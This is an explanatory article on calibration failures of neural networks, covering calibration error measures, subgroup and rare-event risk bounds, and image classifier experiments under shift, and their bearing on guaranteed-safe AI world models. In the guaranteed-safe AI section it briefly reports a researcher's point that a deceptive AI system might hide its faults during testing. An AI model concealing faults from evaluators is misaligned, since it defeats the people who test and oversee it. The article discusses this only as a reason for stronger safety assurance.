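# Calibration Failures of Neural Networks on Subgroups, Rare Classes and Shifted Inputs, and What They Mean for Guaranteed-Safe AI

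## What calibration means and why a safety proof depends on it

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain, about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance, and so on. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the idea decades before machine learning researchers took much interest in it. Machine learning researchers' interest revived around 2017, when they observed that deep neural networks, which underlie most present-day AI, tended to assign their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justified.

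Guaranteed-safe AI, a research programme in AI safety, depends heavily on calibration. It aims to prove mathematically that a system will stay within stated limits of risk. Such a proof has to start from a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and that model may well be a neural network. If the network puts the chance of an accident at one in a thousand when the true chance is one in ten, the system is dangerous even if the proof contains no mistakes.

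For an exact definition, take a model f that reads an input X and outputs a probability f(X) that some event will occur. Let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, the event occurs in a fraction p. Image classifiers and similar models give a probability to each of many labels, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) states two definitions of calibration for them. The full version requires the predicted probabilities of all the labels to match the frequencies. Top-label calibration, which is weaker and more practical, requires only that the probability of the label the model ranks first (the model's confidence) match how often that label is right.

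Most published measurements concern the weaker version, top-label calibration, which ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose a car's classifier gives a certain kind of scene a 90% chance of being clear road, 9.9% of containing a plastic bag and 0.1% of containing a pedestrian. If the road is clear in 90% of such scenes, top-label calibration is perfect, even if the other 10% all contain a pedestrian. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) makes the general point that most of the calibration errors in common use can be zero for a model that is still far from calibrated.

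A forecast can be calibrated and still tell people little. A forecaster who gives the local average chance of rain every day of the year is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a supermarket example in which the same sales distribution is forecast for each of some 10,000 grocery items. Those forecasts can be perfectly calibrated over the whole assortment without helping anyone decide how much of any one item to order. Statisticians call the quality these forecasts lack sharpness.

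Overconfidence is miscalibration in which a model gives a higher probability to being right than the observed frequency supports. A classifier that is 95% confident and 85% accurate is overconfident. So is a collision predictor that gives a 0.1% chance of collision when the real frequency is 2%, because it is in effect 99.9% sure of safety and should be 98% sure. Underestimating danger can get people hurt, which is worse than the time and money wasted by overestimating it, but the usual calibration error counts the two alike. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error can be split exactly into overconfident and underconfident parts, and estimates each.

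### Measuring calibration error

The commonest measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the model's predictions into bins of similar confidence, computes the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the number in all. Take 1,000 images. On 600 of them the model's confidence averages 95% and it is right 90% of the time; on the other 400 its confidence averages 60% and it is right 65% of the time. Both gaps are five percentage points, so the ECE is 0.05. Without the absolute value, underconfidence in the second bin would have cancelled most of the overconfidence in the first and left an error of 0.01.

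ECE is easy to compute but hard to trust, especially on small samples. If a bin holds eight cases, each with a confidence of 70%, and the model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in that bin can be 62.5% or 75% but never 70%. The typical gap (one standard deviation) is 16 points, and with 400 cases it shrinks to about two. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in either direction count as error and push the estimate up. Binning can push it down, because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel out. As Minderer and colleagues explain, ECE can therefore overestimate or underestimate the true error, depending on the sample and the bins.

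This effect can reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues computed the ECE of one family of image classifiers on the same test images with 15, 100 and 5,000 bins, which put 2,667, 400 and 8 images in each bin. With 5,000 bins, the errors rose from a few hundredths to roughly 0.06 and above. Whether the more accurate models in the family looked better or worse calibrated also depended on the number of bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated model the confidence scores of a real image network, made it perfectly calibrated by construction, and drew samples of 200 cases from it a million times. The standard estimate with 15 bins repeatedly showed large calibration errors, although the true error was zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. In tests on ten real networks, the standard estimate identified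 the best of three methods of correcting the probabilities for only three networks, compared with seven for an estimator that Roelofs and colleagues designed to be less biased.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* finds that the estimated ECE falls steadily as the sample grows, and falls fastest when the true calibration error is low. This makes it hard to compare groups of different sizes. If a test set holds 20,000 daytime images and 200 night-time images, the night-time ECE will tend to be higher even if the model is equally well calibrated on both. A small group's ECE should therefore be reported with a benchmark, such as the ECE of equally small random samples from the whole test set.

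V-ECE measures calibration error as the amount a model's predictions would improve if its probabilities were corrected as well as possible. In practice, the correction is fitted on one part of the data and scored on another. On average it does no better than the ideal correction, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true error. Berta and colleagues compared V-ECE with other estimators on tasks where they knew the true error. It was among the most accurate of 17 for two-class problems and the most accurate of five for problems with more classes. They also prove that no estimator can be completely unbiased, even in the simplest setting. Because V-ECE tends to err on the low side, it can give good evidence that a model is miscalibrated but weaker evidence that it is well calibrated, which is what a safety argument needs to show.

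The Brier score does without bins. It is the average of (f − y)², where f is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, count it among the proper scoring rules, penalties that a forecaster minimises, on average, by stating the probability she actually believes. If an event occurs with frequency c among the cases that received forecast f, the expected score for those cases is

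(f − c)² + c(1 − c).

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known, and it is smaller for a forecaster who can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Because the Brier score depends on both calibration and sharpness, it is a fair basis for ranking models, but it is poor for diagnosing them because it doesn't show which of the two is lacking. It is also hard to interpret when events are rare. If an accident happens once in a thousand trips, a model that always predicts 0.1% scores 0.000999, and a model that always predicts 0% scores 0.001.

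### What an average leaves open

All these measures average over a test set, so they describe marginal calibration, which is agreement between probability and frequency over the whole distribution of test cases. Conditional calibration is the same agreement within a stated group or under stated conditions. Marginal calibration does not imply conditional calibration. For example, a bin might hold 1,000 images, each with a confidence of 90%, of which 900 show daylight scenes and 100 show night scenes. If the model is right on 855 of the daylight images and 45 of the night images, its accuracy over the whole bin is 90%, and the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. Yet the model is underconfident on the daylight images, where its accuracy is 95%, and overconfident on the night images, where its accuracy is 45%.

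How far can a group stray from an average that is exactly right? Suppose a model gives everyone the same predicted probability p of some harm, and the harm does occur at an overall rate p. The model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Now pick out a group that makes up a share m of the population. Write r for the true rate in the group and s for the true rate among everyone else. The overall rate is the weighted average of the two:

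m × r + (1 − m) × s = p.

The rate s cannot be negative, so m × r cannot exceed p, and r cannot exceed p/m. A rate cannot exceed 1 either, so the highest possible true rate in the group is min(1, p/m).

If p is 0.1% and m is 1%, then 100,000 car journeys include 100 accidents and 1,000 journeys in the group, such as those made in freezing fog. The average would still match the prediction if all 100 accidents happened in the fog. The true rate there would then be 10%, a hundred times the prediction, and the other 99,000 journeys would have no accidents. If m is no larger than p, which here means at most 100 journeys in fog, every journey in the group could end in an accident. The same argument applies to a model whose predictions vary, taking each set of cases that share a prediction separately, with m as the group's share of that set.

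The example assumes an ECE of exactly zero, which no real network achieves. An ECE of 0.01 would be good for an image classifier. That error is negligible beside predictions of 70% or 90%, but it is ten times the model's prediction of 0.1%, so the overall accident rate in the example could be 1.1%. The ceiling for the group becomes (p + 0.01)/m, which is above 1, so every journey in the fog could end in an accident and the ECE would still be 0.01.

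The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem on its own either. The model that predicts 0.1% for every journey scores 0.000999, while a second model that predicts 10% in fog and zero elsewhere scores 0.0009. The second model's lower score shows that it uses information the first does not, but without that comparison, 0.000999 would give no reason for suspicion.

The bound is the worst case compatible with a correct average, not a forecast, and training on journeys that record the weather encourages a network to learn about fog. But calibration does differ between groups in practice. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on a system for managing the care of high-risk patients, whose calibration error differed by race. Because the system used thresholds on predicted risk to decide who got help, the difference could lead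 to unequal access to care. Such concerns led computer scientists to propose multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection at once.

Testing foggy journeys separately will catch a large calibration failure, provided someone has thought to check for fog. A 10% accident rate will show up in a few dozen journeys. Smaller failures are harder to catch. If the true rate in fog is 1%, ten times the prediction, a test of 200 foggy journeys will still record no accidents about 13% of the time.

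### Groups chosen by the outcome

A regime is a set of conditions that an observer can recognise before the outcome is known, such as freezing fog, night, a particular hospital or a region of the world. This makes regimes fair groups on which to test calibration. Nobody can assign a case to "journeys that ended in an accident" or "patients who fell ill" until the outcome is known, so testing calibration on such groups is a tempting mistake.

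For example, suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a true risk of illness of 10% and 100 have a true risk of 50%. The doctor is a perfect forecaster and tells each patient their true risk. Ninety of the low-risk patients and fifty of the high-risk patients fall ill.

| Group | Patients | Average forecast | Share who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 10% | 900 | 10% | 10% |
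| Forecast of 50% | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Fell ill | 140 | 24% | 100% |
| Stayed well | 860 | 12% | 0% |

The doctor's forecasts match the observed illness rates exactly when patients are grouped by forecast. When the same patients are grouped by outcome, the doctor seems to have badly underestimated the risk to those who fell ill and overestimated it for those who stayed healthy. Any forecaster who can't foresee individual outcomes would appear to make these errors, because the 90 low-risk patients who fell ill looked, beforehand, exactly like the 810 who did not. Tichy gives an even simpler example. Every item in a supermarket has some chance of selling, so its expected sales are above zero, and on a day when it sells nothing the forecast was inevitably too high. He recommends grouping cases by forecast and then looking at what happened.

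Judging forecasters only on cases with extreme outcomes can also reward the wrong one. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations and compared a perfect forecaster, who knew everything knowable in advance, with an "extremist" who added a constant 2.5 to the perfect forecast. Over all the observations, the perfect forecaster's average absolute error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the observations above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the perfect forecaster's error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. After a disaster, the public routinely judges forecasters on the extreme case alone. Lerch and colleagues cite the Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

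The cases a model got wrong form an equally bad group. Hansen and colleagues remark that calibration fails on this group for nearly any imperfect predictor, so a model would have to be perfect to pass that test.

Figures grouped by outcome, such as the share of real pedestrians that a detector finds or the share of cancers that a screening model catches, are still useful. They measure how well a model tells one kind of case from another, not whether its probabilities can be believed. This distinction matters wherever the event of interest is rare. "Images of a rare species" and "record-breaking heat" are both groups defined by outcome, the first by the true label and the second by the measured temperature. Poor results on either may reveal a real fault in the model, or they may be what a perfect forecaster would also have produced. Analyzing the results by forecast or by regime can show which.

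### Guaranteed-safe AI and its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues, defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including the uncertainties. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some comparable assurance that others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The assurance may be a bound on a probability, such as "the chance of leaving the permitted voltage range is below one in a million".

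In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, two of the paper's co-authors explained their goal. Nora Ammann compared AI with civil engineering. In the 1870s, she said, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now state a bridge's tiny chance of failure under a given load. Ben Goldhaber wanted the same for AI in a specific area such as power infrastructure, with "precise calibrated quantifiable estimates of failure rates".

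Consider what the verifier actually establishes. Call the world model M, the system's way of choosing actions π, and the tolerated risk δ. The verifier proves that

P_M(harm | π) ≤ δ.

The people who live near the power station care about a different quantity, the probability of harm in the world when the system follows π. The proof does not link the two quantities. That link depends on evidence that M is accurate, or at least does not understate the danger, in the situations π will lead the system into.

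Suppose a delivery robot may have at most a 0.2% chance of collision each time it crosses a road. Its world model, fitted to a long record of crossings, predicts a 0.1% chance for every crossing, which matches the average rate in the record. The verifier therefore proves that the robot meets its specification. But 1% of the recorded crossings took place at night, and if all the collisions happened then, the collision rate at night is 10%, fifty times the limit. The proof is valid and the world model is perfectly calibrated on average, but the robot would be unsafe to send out at night. If its plans sent it out at night more often than in the record, its average collision rate would also rise above 0.1%. Stricter limits leave room for larger discrepancies. An average risk of one in a million is compatible with a 1% risk under conditions that occur in one case in ten thousand.

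A safety proof does not strictly need a calibrated world model. A model that exaggerated every danger would be miscalibrated, but any upper limit on risk computed from it would still hold. However, a system that had to treat every crossing as deadly could not make deliveries. For a guarantee to be both true and useful, the model must seldom understate the danger in any regime the system will enter, and must not overstate it so much that the system can do nothing, which is close to requiring conditional calibration.

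The 2024 paper ranks approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully. The lowest level has no explicit world model. The next is a trained black-box simulator, a network that has learned from data to predict what happens next and whose workings nobody can read. Above it is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking whether it assigns enough credence to models that human scientists have proposed. The next level consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, perhaps after machine learning helped produce them. Then come models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics. The highest level consists of guarantees that hold in all possible worlds and so need no world model.

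Learning from data therefore has a place on several rungs, but a plain neural predictor belongs near the bottom. It would be unfair to count its failures against the whole programme, but they are relevant because the upper rungs are hard to reach. Verified physics may be feasible for a bridge but is a long way off for a busy street or a hospital ward. For such places, learned models will be available soonest, and even a carefully audited causal model may depend on a neural network to interpret camera images.

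Ammann gave two reasons in the interview for thinking that tests alone cannot show a system to be safe. A deceptive system might hide its faults during testing, and a powerful one is likely to push the world into conditions that no test covered. The second reason applies equally to a world model that engineers trained and validated on past data. Zou (2026) makes a related point about safety engineering in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but an engineer who has to vouch for a vehicle needs to know how its safety changes when visibility worsens or a sensor degrades. Accurate prediction under past conditions does not show that the model can answer this.

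The test record offered in support of a learned world model usually consists of averages. The p/m bound limits what such a record can prove, but it doesn't describe how trained networks actually behave. They might spread their errors evenly, so that a good average is a fair guide to every regime, or they might concentrate them in the fog and the dark. We need measurements to determine whether good average calibration is a reason to trust a model in the conditions on which safety depends.

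## Image classifiers on shifted inputs

Image classifiers make it easy to test whether a network that is well calibrated on average stays well calibrated under unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can measure its calibration on ordinary test images, then measure it again after blurring the images or replacing them with images from another hospital.

Image classifiers can be poorly calibrated even on ordinary images. Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

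Guo and colleagues varied the design of the networks to look for causes. ECE grew as networks became deeper and wider. It was also higher with batch normalisation, a technique that steadies the signals inside a network during training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation, but they offer a plausible mechanism. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the network became worse at estimating its chance of being wrong, and the cross-entropy on test images rose, even as the error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

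### How temperature scaling works

Guo and colleagues also found a cheap remedy, temperature scaling. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax does its work:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a network's scores for "dog", "cat" and "fox" are 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, which changes nothing, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and those below 1 raise it. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

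To choose T, engineers run the network on a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training, and pick the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that exactly one temperature is best as long as the network misclassifies at least one image in the set. At that temperature, the average loss implied by the rescaled probabilities equals the average loss on the true labels. If the network makes no mistakes on the set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which would make the network certain of every answer. A calibration set that is too small can therefore make overconfidence worse. One safeguard they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, though this also prevents engineers from correcting an underconfident network.

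Temperature scaling fits the temperature using an average over one set of images, so the network's behavior on other images doesn't affect the result. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)), where T is the temperature. A network might have a gap of 3 on every clear image, making it 95% confident, but be right only 88% of the time. A temperature of 1.5 would lower its confidence to 88%, matching its accuracy. If the gap shrinks to 2 in fog and accuracy drops to 60%, the uncorrected network would be 88% confident and the corrected one 79%, which is better but still far too high. Fog would need a temperature of about 4.9, which can't be determined from any number of clear images. Guo and colleagues state that their method assumes the training, calibration and test images all come from the same distribution.

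### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted the temperature on undistorted images only, then applied 16 kinds of distortion to the test images, each at five intensities. The table gives the median ECE over the distorted test sets and the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of them exceeded.

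| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error on these images, but it helped less as the distortions grew. At the upper quartile for ImageNet, it removed about a fifth of the error, while an ensemble removed two thirds. Dropout, which averages many predictions from one network with different units randomly switched off, fell between the two.

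Ovadia and colleagues built each ensemble by training the same architecture ten times on the same data from different random starting weights, then averaging the ten sets of probabilities. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree. If one network is 95% sure that an image shows a dog and another is 95% sure that it shows a cat, the average gives neither animal more than 50%. But if all ten networks mistake the same foggy dog for a cat, averaging does not lower their confidence. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better under heavy distortion than the original, so the ensemble's greater size does not seem to explain its success. The drawback is that ten networks need ten times the computation and memory of one.

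Ensembles did not have the lowest calibration error on every dataset. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements by randomly replacing some of the recorded features. The median ECE was 0.097 for the uncorrected network, 0.100 for the ensemble and a slightly worse 0.113 after recalibration by temperature scaling.

All the image networks in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests were ResNets, which rely on small sliding filters called convolutions. Two years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families. The best-calibrated included two newer designs that don't use convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Both were well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images, and their calibration worsened more slowly than that of other families as corruption increased. Model size also seemed less of a concern than it had in 2017, because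 within most families the larger models were only slightly worse calibrated on clean images and were better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

Minderer and colleagues also found that the models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet remained the best on several shifted test sets. They therefore thought it reasonable to hope that good calibration on familiar data would carry over to unforeseen shifts. Ovadia and colleagues were more pessimistic, but they compared ways of correcting or training much the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. A better architecture may improve calibration on both clean and shifted data, even if a correction that works better on clean data does not.

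### Networks that start out underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer with three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 versus 0.038.

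Hekler and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration that contradicts the trend Minderer and colleagues had reported. But most of the trade-off disappears after temperature scaling. The ECE falls to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so ConvNeXt is then both more accurate and better calibrated. Its main problem was uniform underconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct with a single parameter.

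Hekler and colleagues tested the networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity increased, accuracy fell for every network. The ECE of the older networks rose, as expected, but the ECE of the newer ones fell. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by the original ImageNet procedure. The newer networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower there than on ImageNet, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

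The improvement is partly luck. Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six networks, which worsened the older networks' overconfidence but reduced the newer networks' underconfidence. The newer networks also have a real advantage, since their confidence rose less relative to accuracy. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption.

This pattern explains how recalibration can do harm. Suppose a two-class network is 80% confident and 90% accurate on clear images, and 75% confident and 75% accurate in fog. It is underconfident on the clear images but calibrated in fog. The best temperature for the clear images is about 0.63, which raises confidence there to 90%. The same temperature raises confidence in fog from 75% to 85%, making the network overconfident by ten points. Something similar happened to EVA. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 at the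 fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, and the three more elaborate methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also left it worse calibrated than the uncorrected network. Recalibration harmed EVA even on ImageNet-V2, a milder shift. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A, a much harder set.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them, so it exaggerates the overconfidence of the ResNet-50 in this comparison. The effect is weaker for networks of other designs, but it probably still affects those that make similar mistakes. ImageNet-V2 and the graded corruptions are fairer tests because their images were not selected for being misclassified.

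### Scanners, hospitals and camera traps

Artificial blur may poorly represent the shifts in images that a classifier receives in a clinic, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied differences between real image datasets in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks.

| Task | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
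| Chest X-rays, diseased or not | One large collection | Another collection, with different scanners, patients and disease rates |
| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | United States | France and India, with different equipment |
| Breast density, four grades | One type of mammography scanner | Five other scanners, and another kind of image from the first |
| Tissue slides, two classes | Three hospitals | Two hospitals whose slides show different staining |
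| Animals at camera traps, 182 classes | Some locations | Other locations |
| Objects, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |
| Photographs, 17 broad classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Photographs, 30 broad classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |

For each task, they trained six architectures from random starting weights and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge image collections. They repeated this with five training losses, then compared ten methods of post-hoc recalibration. These included temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. They also included energy-based scaling, which sets a temperature for each image based on the overall size of its raw scores.

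Adding images unrelated to the tasks to the calibration set mattered more than the choice of method. In some versions of the methods, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. On all eight tasks, the methods that used textures gave the best calibration on shifted images, with no statistically significant difference among them. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based scaling, a method designed for shifted data. Textures equal to about a tenth of the calibration set struck a good balance on most tasks.

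The gain often came with a higher calibration error on familiar images, sometimes substantially higher. Texture images labelled "equally likely to be anything" raise the temperature. Suppose they raise it from 1.5 to 2.5 for the two-class network in the temperature example. Confidence in fog then falls from 79% to 69%, much closer to the true accuracy of 60%. But confidence on clear images falls from 88% to 77%, although the network is still right 88% of the time. No single temperature suits both conditions, so using the textures reduces the error in fog but increases it on clear images.

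This also helps determine whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident, which neither ECE nor the Brier score indicates. Adding textures to temperature scaling can only raise the temperature, which can only lower confidence. If adding them improved calibration on the shifted images, the networks must have been mostly overconfident on those images after ordinary recalibration.

Training networks to be less confident also improved calibration. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises predictions that put nearly all the probability on one class. Before recalibration, networks trained from scratch with both techniques had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On the tasks with 17 and 30 broad classes, their ECE was half that of ordinarily trained networks. Neither technique was as reliable alone.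 After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat the ordinary one, so engineers who recalibrate have little reason to use a special loss.

Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images, whatever the method of recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues traced this advantage to pretraining rather than model size by comparing a pretrained network with one of the same architecture trained from scratch. Minderer and colleagues pretrained a ResNet on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and found an ECE of about 0.018 each time after temperature scaling. The two results may be compatible, because Minderer and colleagues measured that figure on clean ImageNet images and even their smallest pretraining set was large. Some broad pretraining may help a great deal under shift even if more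 of it adds little on familiar images. The two groups do disagree about model size, because Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse as models trained from scratch grew larger.

Ensembles of only three networks were also better calibrated on shifted images than their individual members, with every strategy tested. Scaling each network before averaging gave lower error on shifted images, while averaging before scaling gave lower error on familiar images in five of the tasks. Textures were very useful for single networks but often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results.

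Calibration results from ImageNet did not always hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. On all four, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than the transformers, whereas on ImageNet the Vision Transformer had been better calibrated than ConvNeXt before recalibration. When they corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen under corruption on ImageNet. They conclude that the networks' resilience on ImageNet came from how they were trained, especially from pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs, and not from their architecture. They did not run the controlled experiments that could separate these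 causes. Whatever the cause, a hospital that picks a network for its calibration on ImageNet would be taking a risk.

### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining on similar images does not guarantee resilience either. Geospatial foundation models are networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images for tasks such as mapping land use. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) checked 152 papers on such models and found that none reported a measure of calibration. They then tested 16 encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on everyday photographs, and one was a simple baseline with random filters. They left each encoder unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its output, and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the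 test images at five levels of severity.

On clear images, the average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite encoders and 0.038 for the everyday ones. At the third level of cloud, it rose to 0.400 and 0.241. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images for each task, did not reduce these errors, which were 0.403 and 0.251 after scaling. Average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, where the average ECE was 0.56 for the satellite encoders and 0.39 for the others. Almost every encoder was overconfident. These figures are a fair test of conditional calibration because cloud is visible before the classifier makes a prediction.

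Temperature scaling barely changed ECE overall, but the changes for some individual encoders were larger and went in both directions. At the third level of cloud, it lowered the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite encoder, by 0.066, from a very high 0.59. It raised the ECE of Swin-Tiny, an encoder for everyday images that had been the best calibrated at that level before scaling, from 0.09 to about 0.16. This increase would be expected if Swin-Tiny, like EVA, was underconfident on clear images.

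Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders did worse because their outputs changed less when the images deteriorated. The satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the everyday encoders 0.61 on a scale where 1 means that the arrangement of the images in the encoder's output stayed the same. A classifier that receives nearly the same numbers will be nearly as confident as before, even if the information it needs has been lost. The evidence is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, was among the least overconfident although its outputs also changed little. The two groups also differed in architecture, size and training recipe.

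Other remedies had mixed results. Averaging five classifiers lowered the ECE of the satellite encoders by a mean of about 0.04 at the third level of cloud. This ensemble was weaker than the kind Ovadia and colleagues used, because all five classifiers relied on the same encoder and their predictions could not differ over anything it had missed. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Letting the system decline the 10% of images on which it was least confident raised accuracy on the rest when the images were clear, but barely helped under severe corruption, because too many of the mistakes were confident ones.

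Encoders' calibration on clear images gave almost no indication of which would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between the clear and cloudy rankings at the third level (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The hope that Minderer and colleagues drew from ImageNet therefore does not hold here. The corruptions were simulated, and some were so severe that perhaps no method could have labelled the images correctly. But the classifiers still gave high probabilities, when a calibrated classifier that could not recognise the ground through cloud would have given low ones.

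### Does shift still mean overconfidence?

When images get harder, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, which moves networks toward overconfidence. The evidence for this is fairly consistent. Hekler and colleagues saw it in all six of their ImageNet networks, including the underconfident ones, and Lehmann and colleagues saw it in almost all of their encoders. An underconfident network can move in this direction and still be underconfident, so the common claim that networks become overconfident under shift conflates the direction of change with the result. Other shifts can have the opposite effect. A network fitted to foggy images might well become underconfident in sunshine, but the shifts that worry safety engineers are mostly those that make images harder.

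A network's position under shift depends on where it started and how far the shift moved it. ConvNeXt began well below the line on ImageNet and stayed below it under severe corruption, so the claim is not true of every modern network's raw probabilities. The distance also varies widely. Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles had an ECE of 0.053 or less on three quarters of the distorted ImageNet sets, whereas the satellite encoders averaged 0.40 at a medium level of cloud. Newer pretraining has not removed the problem. Two of the satellite encoders used DINOv3, a pretraining method from 2025, and had ECEs of 0.26 and 0.33 at the same cloud level.

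The claim holds best for networks that engineers have recalibrated on familiar images, which is standard good practice. Recalibration brings the average gap between confidence and accuracy close to zero, so even a small change in the usual direction makes the network overconfident. If the network was underconfident to begin with, recalibration also removes the underconfidence that would have offset some of the shift's effect. Hekler and colleagues note that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, but whether it makes a system safer depends on the label. Underconfidence that the road is clear will make a car brake too often, while underconfidence that it has detected a pedestrian may make it brake too late.

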